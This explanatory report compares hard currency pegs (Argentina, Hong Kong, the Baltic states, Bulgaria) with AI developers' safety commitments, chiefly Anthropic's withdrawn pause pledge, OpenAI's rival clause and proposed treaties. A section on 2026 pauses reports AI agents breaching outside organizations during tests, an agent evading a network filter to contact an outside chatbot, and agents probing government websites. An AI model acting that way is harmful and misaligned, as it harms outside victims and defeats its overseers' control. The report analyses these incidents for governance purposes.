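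This plan would still have hurt borrowers who earned the new currency and owed dollars, and some banks would probably have failed. De la Torre and colleagues also concede that people might have been reluctant to accept the new currency, causing its value to fall sharply. Politicians would probably have supported the plan only once a crisis had begun, when there was least time to organize it.

In October 2001 Hausmann proposed converting all debts into pesos before letting the currency float, so that devaluation would not increase them. The term γD would then disappear from the condition above. Creditors would lose, but Hausmann and Velasco argue that creditors might still recover more from a growing economy than from bankrupt borrowers. De la Torre and colleagues consider this the worst option, because savers who heard of the plan would rush to withdraw their dollars. The government would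 have to freeze deposits first, and once it had converted them, people would try to exchange their pesos for dollars as soon as they could. Something like this happened in 2002, but Hausmann and Velasco blame the government's chaotic execution. The conversion coincided with a default and a deposit freeze, so we cannot tell from the evidence which side is right.

The IMF could have prepared an exit from the peg but did not. According to the Independent Evaluation Office, its staff began to study possible exits after Brazil's devaluation in 1999, but did not raise them with the Argentine government or the IMF's board. They considered the exchange rate the government's choice, and feared that a leak would set off an attack on the peso. In January 2001 the IMF increased its lending without a plan for what to do if the program failed. The government refused to discuss alternatives, and the IMF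 did not insist. The evaluators conclude that some of the money the IMF spent defending the peg in 2001 could have reduced the cost of leaving it.

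## Hard pegs that survived or ended in order

Argentina's peg ended in default and a deposit freeze, but other hard pegs have survived large shocks. Hong Kong has kept its link to the US dollar since 1983. Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria kept currency boards until they adopted the euro. Latvia, whose peg was almost as rigid, refused to devalue during a very deep recession and joined the euro a few years later.

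### Hong Kong's link to the dollar

Hong Kong fixed its exchange rate during a currency panic, while Britain and China were negotiating over the territory's future. The Hong Kong dollar, then floating, fell from 6.5 to 9.6 per US dollar during 1983, according to the South China Morning Post. Shops began to quote prices in US dollars and refuse local notes. On October 17 the government tied the currency to the US dollar at 7.8.

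The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's de facto central bank, now runs the link as a currency board. *Monetary Stability*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, describes how it works. If the currency weakens to 7.85 per US dollar, the HKMA must sell US dollars at that price to any bank that asks. The bank pays from its account at the HKMA, so the total in these accounts, called the Aggregate Balance, shrinks. Banks then have less cash to lend each other, and interest rates rise until holding Hong Kong dollars becomes attractive again.

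Speculators tested this mechanism in October 1997, after Thailand and several of its neighbors had floated their currencies. The HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019) is a first-hand account by Norman Chan, who led part of the defense and was the HKMA's chief executive when the account was published. The Aggregate Balance was normally only HK$2 billion to HK$3 billion, so heavy selling of Hong Kong dollars quickly used it up. On October 23 the overnight interest rate briefly reached almost 300 percent.

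At 300 percent a year, borrowing for one night costs about 0.8 percent of the sum borrowed, roughly the same as borrowing for a month at 10 percent. The overnight rate fell back within days, but the one-month rate, which determined what banks paid to fund mortgages, stayed above 10 percent for several months. The link survived, but property prices fell by almost half in a year, hurting people who had nothing to do with the attack.

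### The double play of August 1998

By the following summer, speculators had found a way around high interest rates, a strategy the HKMA called the double play. According to Chan, they borrowed about HK$30 billion while rates were low, so a later spike would not raise their costs. They also sold shares and share-index futures. If they then sold the currency, the board would automatically push up interest rates, share prices would fall, and they would profit from the fall even if the peg held.

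The currency board's rules included no response to it. On August 14 the government began buying shares and futures with the Exchange Fund, the reserves that back the currency. The government had told almost nobody, and the fund had never invested directly in shares. A companion article in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019) series puts the purchases at HK$118 billion over ten trading days, about 18 percent of the fund, spread over 33 companies. On the last day, August 28, turnover reached a record HK$79 billion, and the HKMA was almost the only buyer. The share index closed at 7,830, up 18 percent since the operation began, and Chan believed the speculators had been aiming to push it down to 4,000.

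The South China Morning Post's *Take the praise for boldness* recounts that Donald Tsang, the financial secretary, later said his only other choices had been exchange controls or abandoning the peg. The column notes that he doubled the government's money in less than two years but questions whether he needed to intervene at all. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) objects to the word "manipulators", since what one person calls manipulation another calls trading, and points out that shares had already fallen by more than half after a bubble burst. The profit shows that shares were cheap in August 1998, which the government could not have known, but it is little evidence of whether the peg would have failed without the purchases.

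Events abroad also helped. Russia devalued and defaulted on August 17, three days into the operation. The resulting losses contributed to the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, and banks cut the credit that speculators depended on. Chan describes a sudden unwinding of bets across Asia, in which the yen rose over 15 percent in a few days in October. In its report on 1998, the HKMA credits the recovery partly to a "more benign external environment".

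Hong Kong kept its peg in 1998 by buying shares with its Exchange Fund, a step the peg's rules did not provide for. British ministers had similarly protected the pound's convertibility into gold by letting the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Argentina had no fund comparable to Hong Kong's to spend in 2001, when its government was already struggling to borrow.

Keeping the peg also meant that Hong Kong's costs had to fall, because its competitors had devalued. Consumer prices fell from late 1998 until 2004, and unemployment rose from about 2 percent before the crisis to more than 8 percent in 2003. Hong Kong could bear this more easily than Argentina because its government had almost no debt and most local borrowers owed Hong Kong dollars.

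### A narrower role for judgment

After the attack, the HKMA wrote down more of what it would do. In September 1998 it formally promised banks that it would buy Hong Kong dollars at a stated rate, initially 7.75 to the US dollar. It also made it easier for banks to borrow overnight against the government's Exchange Fund paper, so that a modest outflow would no longer send interest rates to extremes. According to the HKMA's *Milestones of Monetary Reform*, the promised rate began moving to 7.80 in April 1999, by 0.0001 a day. The move took 500 days, and each step was too small to be worth betting on.

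The HKMA could still choose how far to let the currency strengthen. In May 2005 it promised to buy US dollars at 7.75 and moved the weak limit to 7.85, which created the present band. The HKMA's *Refinements to the Operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2005) describes the aim as removing uncertainty about the strong side. The HKMA's *The Linked Exchange Rate System* (2023) describes the 1998 and 2005 changes as making the system more rule-based. They also made it a little less rigid, since the rate can now move by about 1.3 percent across the band.

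In 2025 the Hong Kong dollar touched both edges of its trading band. Investors needed the currency to pay for Hong Kong shares, and in early May the rate hit the strong edge, 7.75, four times. The HKMA bought US dollars, and the Aggregate Balance rose from HK$44.6 billion to HK$173.4 billion in a month. With so much cash in the banking system, overnight rates fell almost to zero while US rates stayed above 4 percent.

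Traders responded by borrowing Hong Kong dollars and holding US dollars. Someone who bought US dollars at 7.80 could lose at most about 0.6 percent if the currency returned to the strong edge, and an interest gap of 4 percentage points a year would make up that loss in two months. These trades pushed the rate to the weak limit on June 26, for the first time since May 2023. The HKMA sold US dollars for HK$9.42 billion that day (HKMA, 2025). The HKMA's *Record of discussion of meeting of Exchange Fund Advisory Committee* for June to October records 12 interventions by mid-August, totaling HK$119.95 billion. The Aggregate Balance fell to about HK$54 billion, interest rates rose, and the currency moved away from the limit.

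The sums were larger than in 1998, but the test was much milder. The traders were earning the difference between two interest rates and could profit without any change in the peg. Their confidence in the band made the trade safe, and the HKMA could end it just by keeping its promise.

The HKMA did not have to intervene in the first half of 2026, according to its *Record of Discussion of the Meeting of the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee* (2026), which covers the period to April 22, and its *Record of discussion of meeting of Exchange Fund Advisory Committee* (2026), which continues to June 22. The Hong Kong dollar then weakened gradually. Leung's *Widening HKD-USD rate gap pushes HKD towards 7.8500 weak-side CU* (2026) reports that Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, blamed a wider gap between local and US interest rates and weaker demand for shares. By October 13 the currency was at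 7.8475 to the US dollar, but it had not touched the 7.85 limit since the summer of 2025, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong dollar nears weak end of trading band, HKMA intervention looms*.

Yue told lawmakers in 2026 that the HKMA had no plans to change Hong Kong's currency link and that a basket of currencies would be technically harder to run, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong's Exchange Fund posts a $34.5 bln return in Q1*. With no planned exit, the link depends on the authorities being able to defend it indefinitely.

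### Boards that ended in the euro

Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria also adopted currency boards after severe inflation, but their boards eventually came to have an end point. Estonia fixed its kroon to the German mark in June 1992, soon after leaving the Soviet ruble. Lithuania fixed the litas to the US dollar in April 1994 and switched the peg to the euro in February 2002. Bulgaria introduced its board in July 1997, after a banking collapse and a brief hyperinflation, and tied the lev first to the mark and later to the euro.

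All three countries joined the European Union, whose newer members commit to adopting the euro once they meet conditions on inflation, interest rates, public finances and exchange-rate stability. They must also spend at least two years in the exchange rate mechanism, the successor to the one Britain left in 1992. The mechanism allows a currency to move by 15 percent either way, but these countries kept their currency boards while they were in it, as a unilateral commitment.

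| | Board began | Euro adopted | Conversion rate per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1992 | January 1, 2011 | 15.6466 kroons |
| Lithuania | 1994 | January 1, 2015 | 3.4528 litas |
| Bulgaria | 1997 | January 1, 2026 | 1.95583 leva |

Each country converted at the rate its currency board was already defending. A deposit of 1,000 kroons in Estonia was worth €63.91 both on the last day of the old currency and the next morning, so savers had nothing to gain by selling kroons before the change. When investors expect a peg to end in a float, by contrast, they have to guess the new price, and those who expect it to be lower sell beforehand.

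Adopting the euro also addressed two dangers that had made Argentina's exit so damaging. Many households and firms in these countries had borrowed in euros while earning local currency. After adoption they earned euros too, so a devaluation could no longer raise their debts relative to their incomes. Banks gained access to European Central Bank lending, which eased the difficulty currency boards had in acting as lender of last resort. But borrowers who lost their jobs still could not repay, and the countries gave up any later chance to devalue.

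The end point helped only while people expected the country to reach it with the parity intact. Lithuania applied to adopt the euro in 2006, failed because its inflation was about a tenth of a percentage point too high, and then waited nearly nine years. In 2009 output fell by around 15 percent in both Estonia and Lithuania, and their interbank interest rates rose well above those in the euro area, which suggests that investors saw some risk of devaluation. Estonia cut its budget during the slump and qualified in 2010. The gap between its rates and the euro area's narrowed as adoption approached.

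In June 2014, Bulgarian depositors ran on Corporate Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest, and then on a second bank. The government gave the second bank cash, and the peg held. Depositors doubted those particular banks more than the lev, whereas Argentines in 2001 had withdrawn money from almost every bank. Bulgaria entered the exchange rate mechanism only in 2020, and the EU's governments gave final approval for it to adopt the euro in July 2025.

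In 1992 the prospect of the single currency made pegs easier to attack. The later entrants were better protected because their currency boards and euro debts made devaluation a much less attractive response.

### Latvia refuses to devalue

From 2005 Latvia's central bank kept the lats within 1 percent of a fixed euro rate, although the country had no formal currency board. Cheap loans, many from Swedish-owned banks, fed a housing boom, and by 2008 nearly 90 percent of lending was in foreign currency. In November 2008 a run on Parex, the largest locally owned bank, forced the government to take it over. The central bank was spending its reserves to defend the lats.

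In December the EU, the IMF, the Nordic countries and other lenders agreed to provide €7.5 billion, about a third of Latvia's annual output. In return the government would keep the peg at its existing rate and bring down the deficit. It cut public-sector pay by about a quarter, closed schools and hospitals, and raised taxes. Economists call this an internal devaluation, because wages and prices fall instead of the currency.

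Latvia's output fell by a fifth to a quarter from its peak, depending on the data used. Unemployment rose from about 6 percent in 2007 to about 20 percent in early 2010. About 70,000 more people left than arrived in 2009 and 2010, around 3 percent of the population, and many of those who left were young. Latvia was growing again by 2011 and adopted the euro on January 1, 2014, at the exchange rate it had defended.

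Supporters of the peg argued that devaluation would have ruined people with euro debts while doing little for exports, since Latvian exporters depended heavily on imported materials. It might also have set off attacks on the Estonian and Lithuanian currencies. But cutting wages also makes a foreign debt harder to repay, and people who lost their jobs because the currency was overvalued had no income to repay it with. A household that earned 1,000 lats a month and owed a euro payment worth 300 lats would spend 30 percent of its income on the debt. That share would rise to 37.5 percent after a 20 percent pay cut, and to about 43 percent after a 30 percent devaluation with pay unchanged.

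Paul Krugman compared Latvia with Argentina in December 2008. Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, admitted in 2012 that he too had expected the peg to lead to disaster. He said Latvia had made a real recovery, though unemployment was still high. He and two colleagues later found that much of the gain in competitiveness came from higher productivity, and that lower private-sector wages contributed less than the term "internal devaluation" suggests.

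Critics of the defense point to Iceland, whose currency collapsed in 2008 but whose output and employment fell much less than Latvia's, and to Poland, which let its currency fall and avoided recession in 2009. Both comparisons are loose, because Latvia's boom had been more extreme than Poland's, and Iceland imposed capital controls and left foreign creditors with much of its banks' losses. Some of Latvia's slump would have happened under any exchange rate. The peg clearly did not have to collapse, as many had predicted it would, but a devaluation early in 2009, with debt relief, might have done less harm. The fall in unemployment also overstates how well Latvians did, because some of the unemployed emigrated.

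### What separated these cases from Argentina

Ample reserves alone do not explain the difference. At the end of 2025, assets worth 110 percent of the monetary base backed Hong Kong's currency, while Argentina's net reserves in 2000 were above 150 percent of its base. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because Hong Kong also counts HK$1,337 billion of Exchange Fund paper in its base. Leaving that paper out, as the Argentine ratio does, would raise Hong Kong's backing to about 320 percent, but the Exchange Fund must still repay the paper.

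Hong Kong can also draw on the rest of the fund. At the end of October 2026 the fund's total assets were HK$4,329 billion, compared with a monetary base of HK$2,095 billion, according to figures in etnet's *本港10月外匯基金總資產為43293億港元，按月下跌209億元* (2026). Even the whole fund could not cover every bank deposit if all savers wanted US dollars at once. No currency board's reserves could, so a board's survival depends on what savers expect the government to do.

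The table compares the countries during their main crises. The debt figures are approximate shares of GDP before the crisis.

| | Public debt | Adjustment of pay and prices | Outside support | End of the peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1997–98 | Almost none | Prices fell until 2004 | None; used its own reserves | Still in place |
| Estonia, 2008–10 | 5% | Average pay fell in 2009 | Swedish parent banks | Euro, 2011 |
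| Lithuania, 2008–10 | 15% | Average pay fell | Nordic parent banks | Euro, 2015 |
| Bulgaria, 2008–10 | 15% | Pay kept rising | Foreign parent banks | Euro, 2026 |
| Latvia, 2008–10 | Under 10% | Large cuts in public pay | EU, IMF and Nordic loans | Euro, 2014 |
| Argentina, 1998–2002 | Under 40% | Prices fell 4% in three years | IMF loans until December 2001 | Default and devaluation |

Low public debt gave the surviving governments room to borrow during a slump. Latvia's debt rose from under 10 percent of GDP to over 40 percent, a level at which Argentina was already losing lenders' trust. Foreign ownership had not saved Argentine banks from the run, but in the Baltic states foreign parent banks largely kept funding their local branches and subsidiaries, partly because withdrawing would have destroyed the value of their existing loans.

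The exit route made the sacrifices easier to defend politically. A Latvian government could tell voters that two or three hard years would lead to the euro, while Argentina's could promise only that the peg would continue. But the cases are few, and the EU members had low debt, outside support and a planned exit all at once, so nobody can measure how much the planned exit alone contributed. Bulgaria, which waited longest to adopt the euro, also had the mildest crisis of the four in 2009.

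### Leaving in calm or under pressure

Most governments that peg their currencies have no currency union like the euro to join. In *Exit Strategies*, Eichengreen, Masson, Ötker and colleagues (1998) expected many developing and transition economies to benefit from more flexible exchange rates as capital became more mobile, and considered how they might make the change. The advice usually drawn from this work is to leave a peg while money is flowing in and the currency is strong, after putting budgets and monetary policy in order.

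Timing matters because savers have a reason to move their money out early only if they expect the currency to fall when the peg ends. A government that exits during a calm period also has reserves left to smooth the change. But the calm helps only if the government uses it to prepare. Cheney, summarizing IMF research on moves from fixed to floating rates, stresses that success depends on managing institutional and operational questions well, whether the exit is orderly or made under stress.

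Governments rarely want to leave a hard peg when leaving is easiest. While capital is flowing in, the peg appears to be working and voters see no reason to give it up, as in Argentina in 1996 and 1997. By the time the harm is obvious, announcing an exit may start a run. The countries that joined the euro avoided this problem because they had agreed to adopt it before the crisis came. A government planning to float its currency can settle the procedure in advance, but it cannot promise savers the old exchange rate afterwards.

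Comparisons between crisis exits and orderly ones also overstate the benefit of an orderly exit. Countries that abandon a peg under pressure usually already have weaker banks, larger debts or a more overvalued currency. Those problems cause some of their later losses, which would have followed an orderly exit too.

The surviving pegs can also mislead. Suppose that 100 hard pegs each have a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year. After 20 years, about 36 are left. Someone who studies only those 36 will find no collapses and may conclude that the pegs were always safe. In 1995 Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff looked for sizable economies with open capital markets that had kept a fixed rate for at least five years. They found only six, including Hong Kong and Thailand. Thailand's peg collapsed two years later. Argentina's currency board would also have counted as a survivor from 1996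 to 2000, and the fact that it had withstood the run of 1995 would have seemed to prove its strength.

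## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Like a government adopting a peg, Anthropic wanted others to trust a promise that might later be expensive to keep. Unlike a peg, the promise was never exposed to a speculative attack, because traders could not bet against it. The comparisons with currencies below are inferences, because Anthropic and its critics did not argue in those terms.

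### If-then commitments

Anthropic's pledge was an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution once an AI system reaches a stated capability or risk level. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, the developer also promises to delay building or releasing a model, if necessary, until the precaution is ready.

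His main example is a model that could guide an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model reaches this "tripwire", its developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

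People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a promise, because those who expect dangerous models soon would also expect precautions soon, and those who expect them late or never would expect to give up little beyond the cost of testing.

It is much harder to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Ideally, researchers would compare amateurs trying to make a weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody could do this safely. Researchers can use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive, or give the model quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the quick tests is probably safe, but a good result is inconclusive. Unlike a currency's parity, an AI threshold therefore depends on expert judgment.

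### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time needed ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training, delay releases or both whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to take the precautions they required.

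Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the security required for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

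Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This provision would have made the promise easier to keep, whereas governments often made pegs credible by letting them become more damaging to break.

The policy had one exception for the actions of others. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. A footnote also ruled out judging the risk of Anthropic's models against that of other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

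Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, so the pledge was easier to change than a currency law. Still, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

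### How the exception widened

By May 2025 the exception covered competitors as well as rogue states. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and the competitor's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

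METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recommended a similar clause in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes METR's advice that a company using the clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards for the next level were not ready | Only in an extreme emergency |
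| 2.2, May 2025 | Whenever it could not provide the required safeguards or equally good temporary ones | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For very capable models, if it had a clear lead or its rivals had strong safeguards that it could not yet match | The promise to delay applies only under these conditions |

Anthropic's 2025 clause does not clearly meet either of Eichengreen and Wyplosz's conditions for a credible escape clause. Outsiders can't easily verify that a rival is about to pass a threshold, and Anthropic's own progress may be one reason the rival is hurrying.

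### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong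 evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a race where some companies have weak safeguards.

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If that explanation relies heavily on the dangers already posed by rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

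Later amendments strengthened this oversight somewhat. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

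Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this evidence was too weak to persuade them.

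The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, puts more weight on faults in the original design. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would pass the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way for the company to secure its model weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its work almost as severely. He thinks such a pause would have been a bad idea, since nobody could yet prove the danger and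 people might have seen it as crying wolf.

He also thinks that rigid promises can direct effort to the wrong work. The ASL-3 requirements pushed many departments to cooperate on blocking dangerous requests, and he believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy. But on security, he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from many smaller improvements. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting and abstract that they did not create the same urgency.

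*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organization GovAI, reports a more serious side effect. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky likewise writes in his post that the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures" because staff knew what a declaration would require.

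His remark is evidence of pressure, but not of a wrong judgment. At the one threshold where Anthropic had to act, it erred on the side of caution. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But ASL-3 was a manageable burden, and Anthropic would be more tempted to judge a model safe if the alternative were a pause of several years.

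### What the critics replied

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he admits that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

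Williams and Freund argue that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act, they say, and a report in which the company admits high risk but carries on will get less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding new disclosures. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

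They nevertheless came to view the change more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not keep. The 2025 clause would have let Anthropic proceed while keeping the pledge in name, but it would also have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

Their argument explains why a promise nobody believes is worth little, but not why Anthropic's promise had to be so easy to change. Kydland and Prescott had suggested that rule changes take effect only after a delay. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish amendments before they took effect, but set no minimum notice period. Version 3.0 lets it publish them on the day they take effect. A six-month notice period, for example, would have given employees, customers and legislators time to respond while the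 pledge was still in force.

### Temptation or competition

Time inconsistency is a conflict between a promise and its maker's own later incentives. A company gains trust when it promises to pause, but does not have to give anything up until the pause is due. In a competitive race, the conflict is with rivals' incentives, and a firmer promise by one company does not resolve it.

Suppose a safety-minded company values the outcome at 4 if it and its rival both pause, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it pauses alone. If the rival will continue regardless, a binding promise to pause leaves the company with 0 instead of 1. The company's own incentives are also a problem if it values continuing while its rival pauses at more than 4. If it values that outcome at 3, it will willingly keep to a joint pause, but at 5 it will be tempted to cheat, and a penalty for cheating would help.

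Anthropic describes itself as the first kind of company, and its conditional promises to delay are consistent with that. But competition does not fully explain the withdrawal. Anthropic had foreseen a race in 2023, when it refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. By 2025 it also had a clause that would have released it from the pledge if a rival behaved recklessly, but it gave up the pledge before it had to use that clause.

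Some earlier changes look more like a company easing a rule as the rule began to constrain it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic said that the first commitment added needless complexity and that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. These reasons did not concern rivals and may be sound, but the timing is also what one would expect from time inconsistency.

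A third possibility is that the original rule was a mistake. Flood and Isard argued that nobody can describe the most important shocks in advance, and Anthropic wrote its policy when language models were little more than chat programs. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would interpret it. A company that learns its rule is unworkable has a reason to change it even if it faces no temptation or rivals.

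The evidence does not clearly separate the three explanations. Anthropic kept its promise at ASL-3, when the cost was reasonable, and withdrew it before the levels where the cost might have been enormous, as all three predict. The explanations also overlap, because competition is part of the reason a pause costs a company so much. Competition is probably the best explanation for why Anthropic would not promise a pause of several years, since rivals could overtake it in that time. The version 3.0 promises could provide a better test. If Anthropic gains a clear lead and still does not delay, competition will not be the reason. Unfortunately, Anthropic itself will judge whether it has such a lead.

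### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, stating in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

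OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's was at the time, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a model but may not know whether a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold. They may still disagree about whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

Clauses like these could also lead companies to lower their safeguards one after another, each citing the one before. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would limit how far it could lower its own safeguards, but that limit would fall along with the rival's standards. Companies that expect others to use these clauses also have less reason to invest in expensive safeguards, much as expected devaluation made devaluation more likely in the European Monetary System.

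### Pauses without a fixed rule

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked outside organizations during tests. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

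OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic described its own narrower measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

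| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face | Probably the three breaches | An agent evading a filter, or the probing of government sites |
| Scope | Training aimed at releasing its latest models, and its largest planned run | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
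| Length and resumption | Two weeks; the largest run resumed on August 28 | Several weeks | No fixed end; OpenAI will resume training when it is confident in additional safeguards |

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work alone, even in a race and without a rigid rule, but not that it would stop for years. The August pauses lasted only weeks, so a rival could not gain much ground. The incidents had already happened and involved outside victims or targets, so they were much easier to recognize than a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was meant for a harder case, in which a company suspects that a model is dangerous but nobody has been harmed yet.

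Discretion also left outsiders without a standard for judging whether work should resume. OpenAI set the condition for ending its September pause and will decide when it has met that condition. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also have judged its own compliance, but outsiders could at least have compared its decision with published requirements.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

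Unlike a single company's pledge, the accord includes several direct competitors. But its reported terms concern how each company supervises itself, so they do not assure a company that its rivals would stop if it did. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards depends on strong evidence of what those safeguards are, which outside auditors could supply if the companies let them share their findings. A company that disliked an auditor's findings could leave the accord without legal penalty.

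## Exit and enforcement in proposed international AI agreements

Under company pledges and the White House accord, a company cannot be sure that its rivals will pause too, so some researchers have proposed agreements between governments, backed by inspections and penalties. These proposals borrow mainly from arms control, so the comparisons with currencies below are this report's inferences.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, called for a moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI far more capable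 than people would cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress toward such AI until developers can make it safely, which they think could take decades.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The draft limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
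| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

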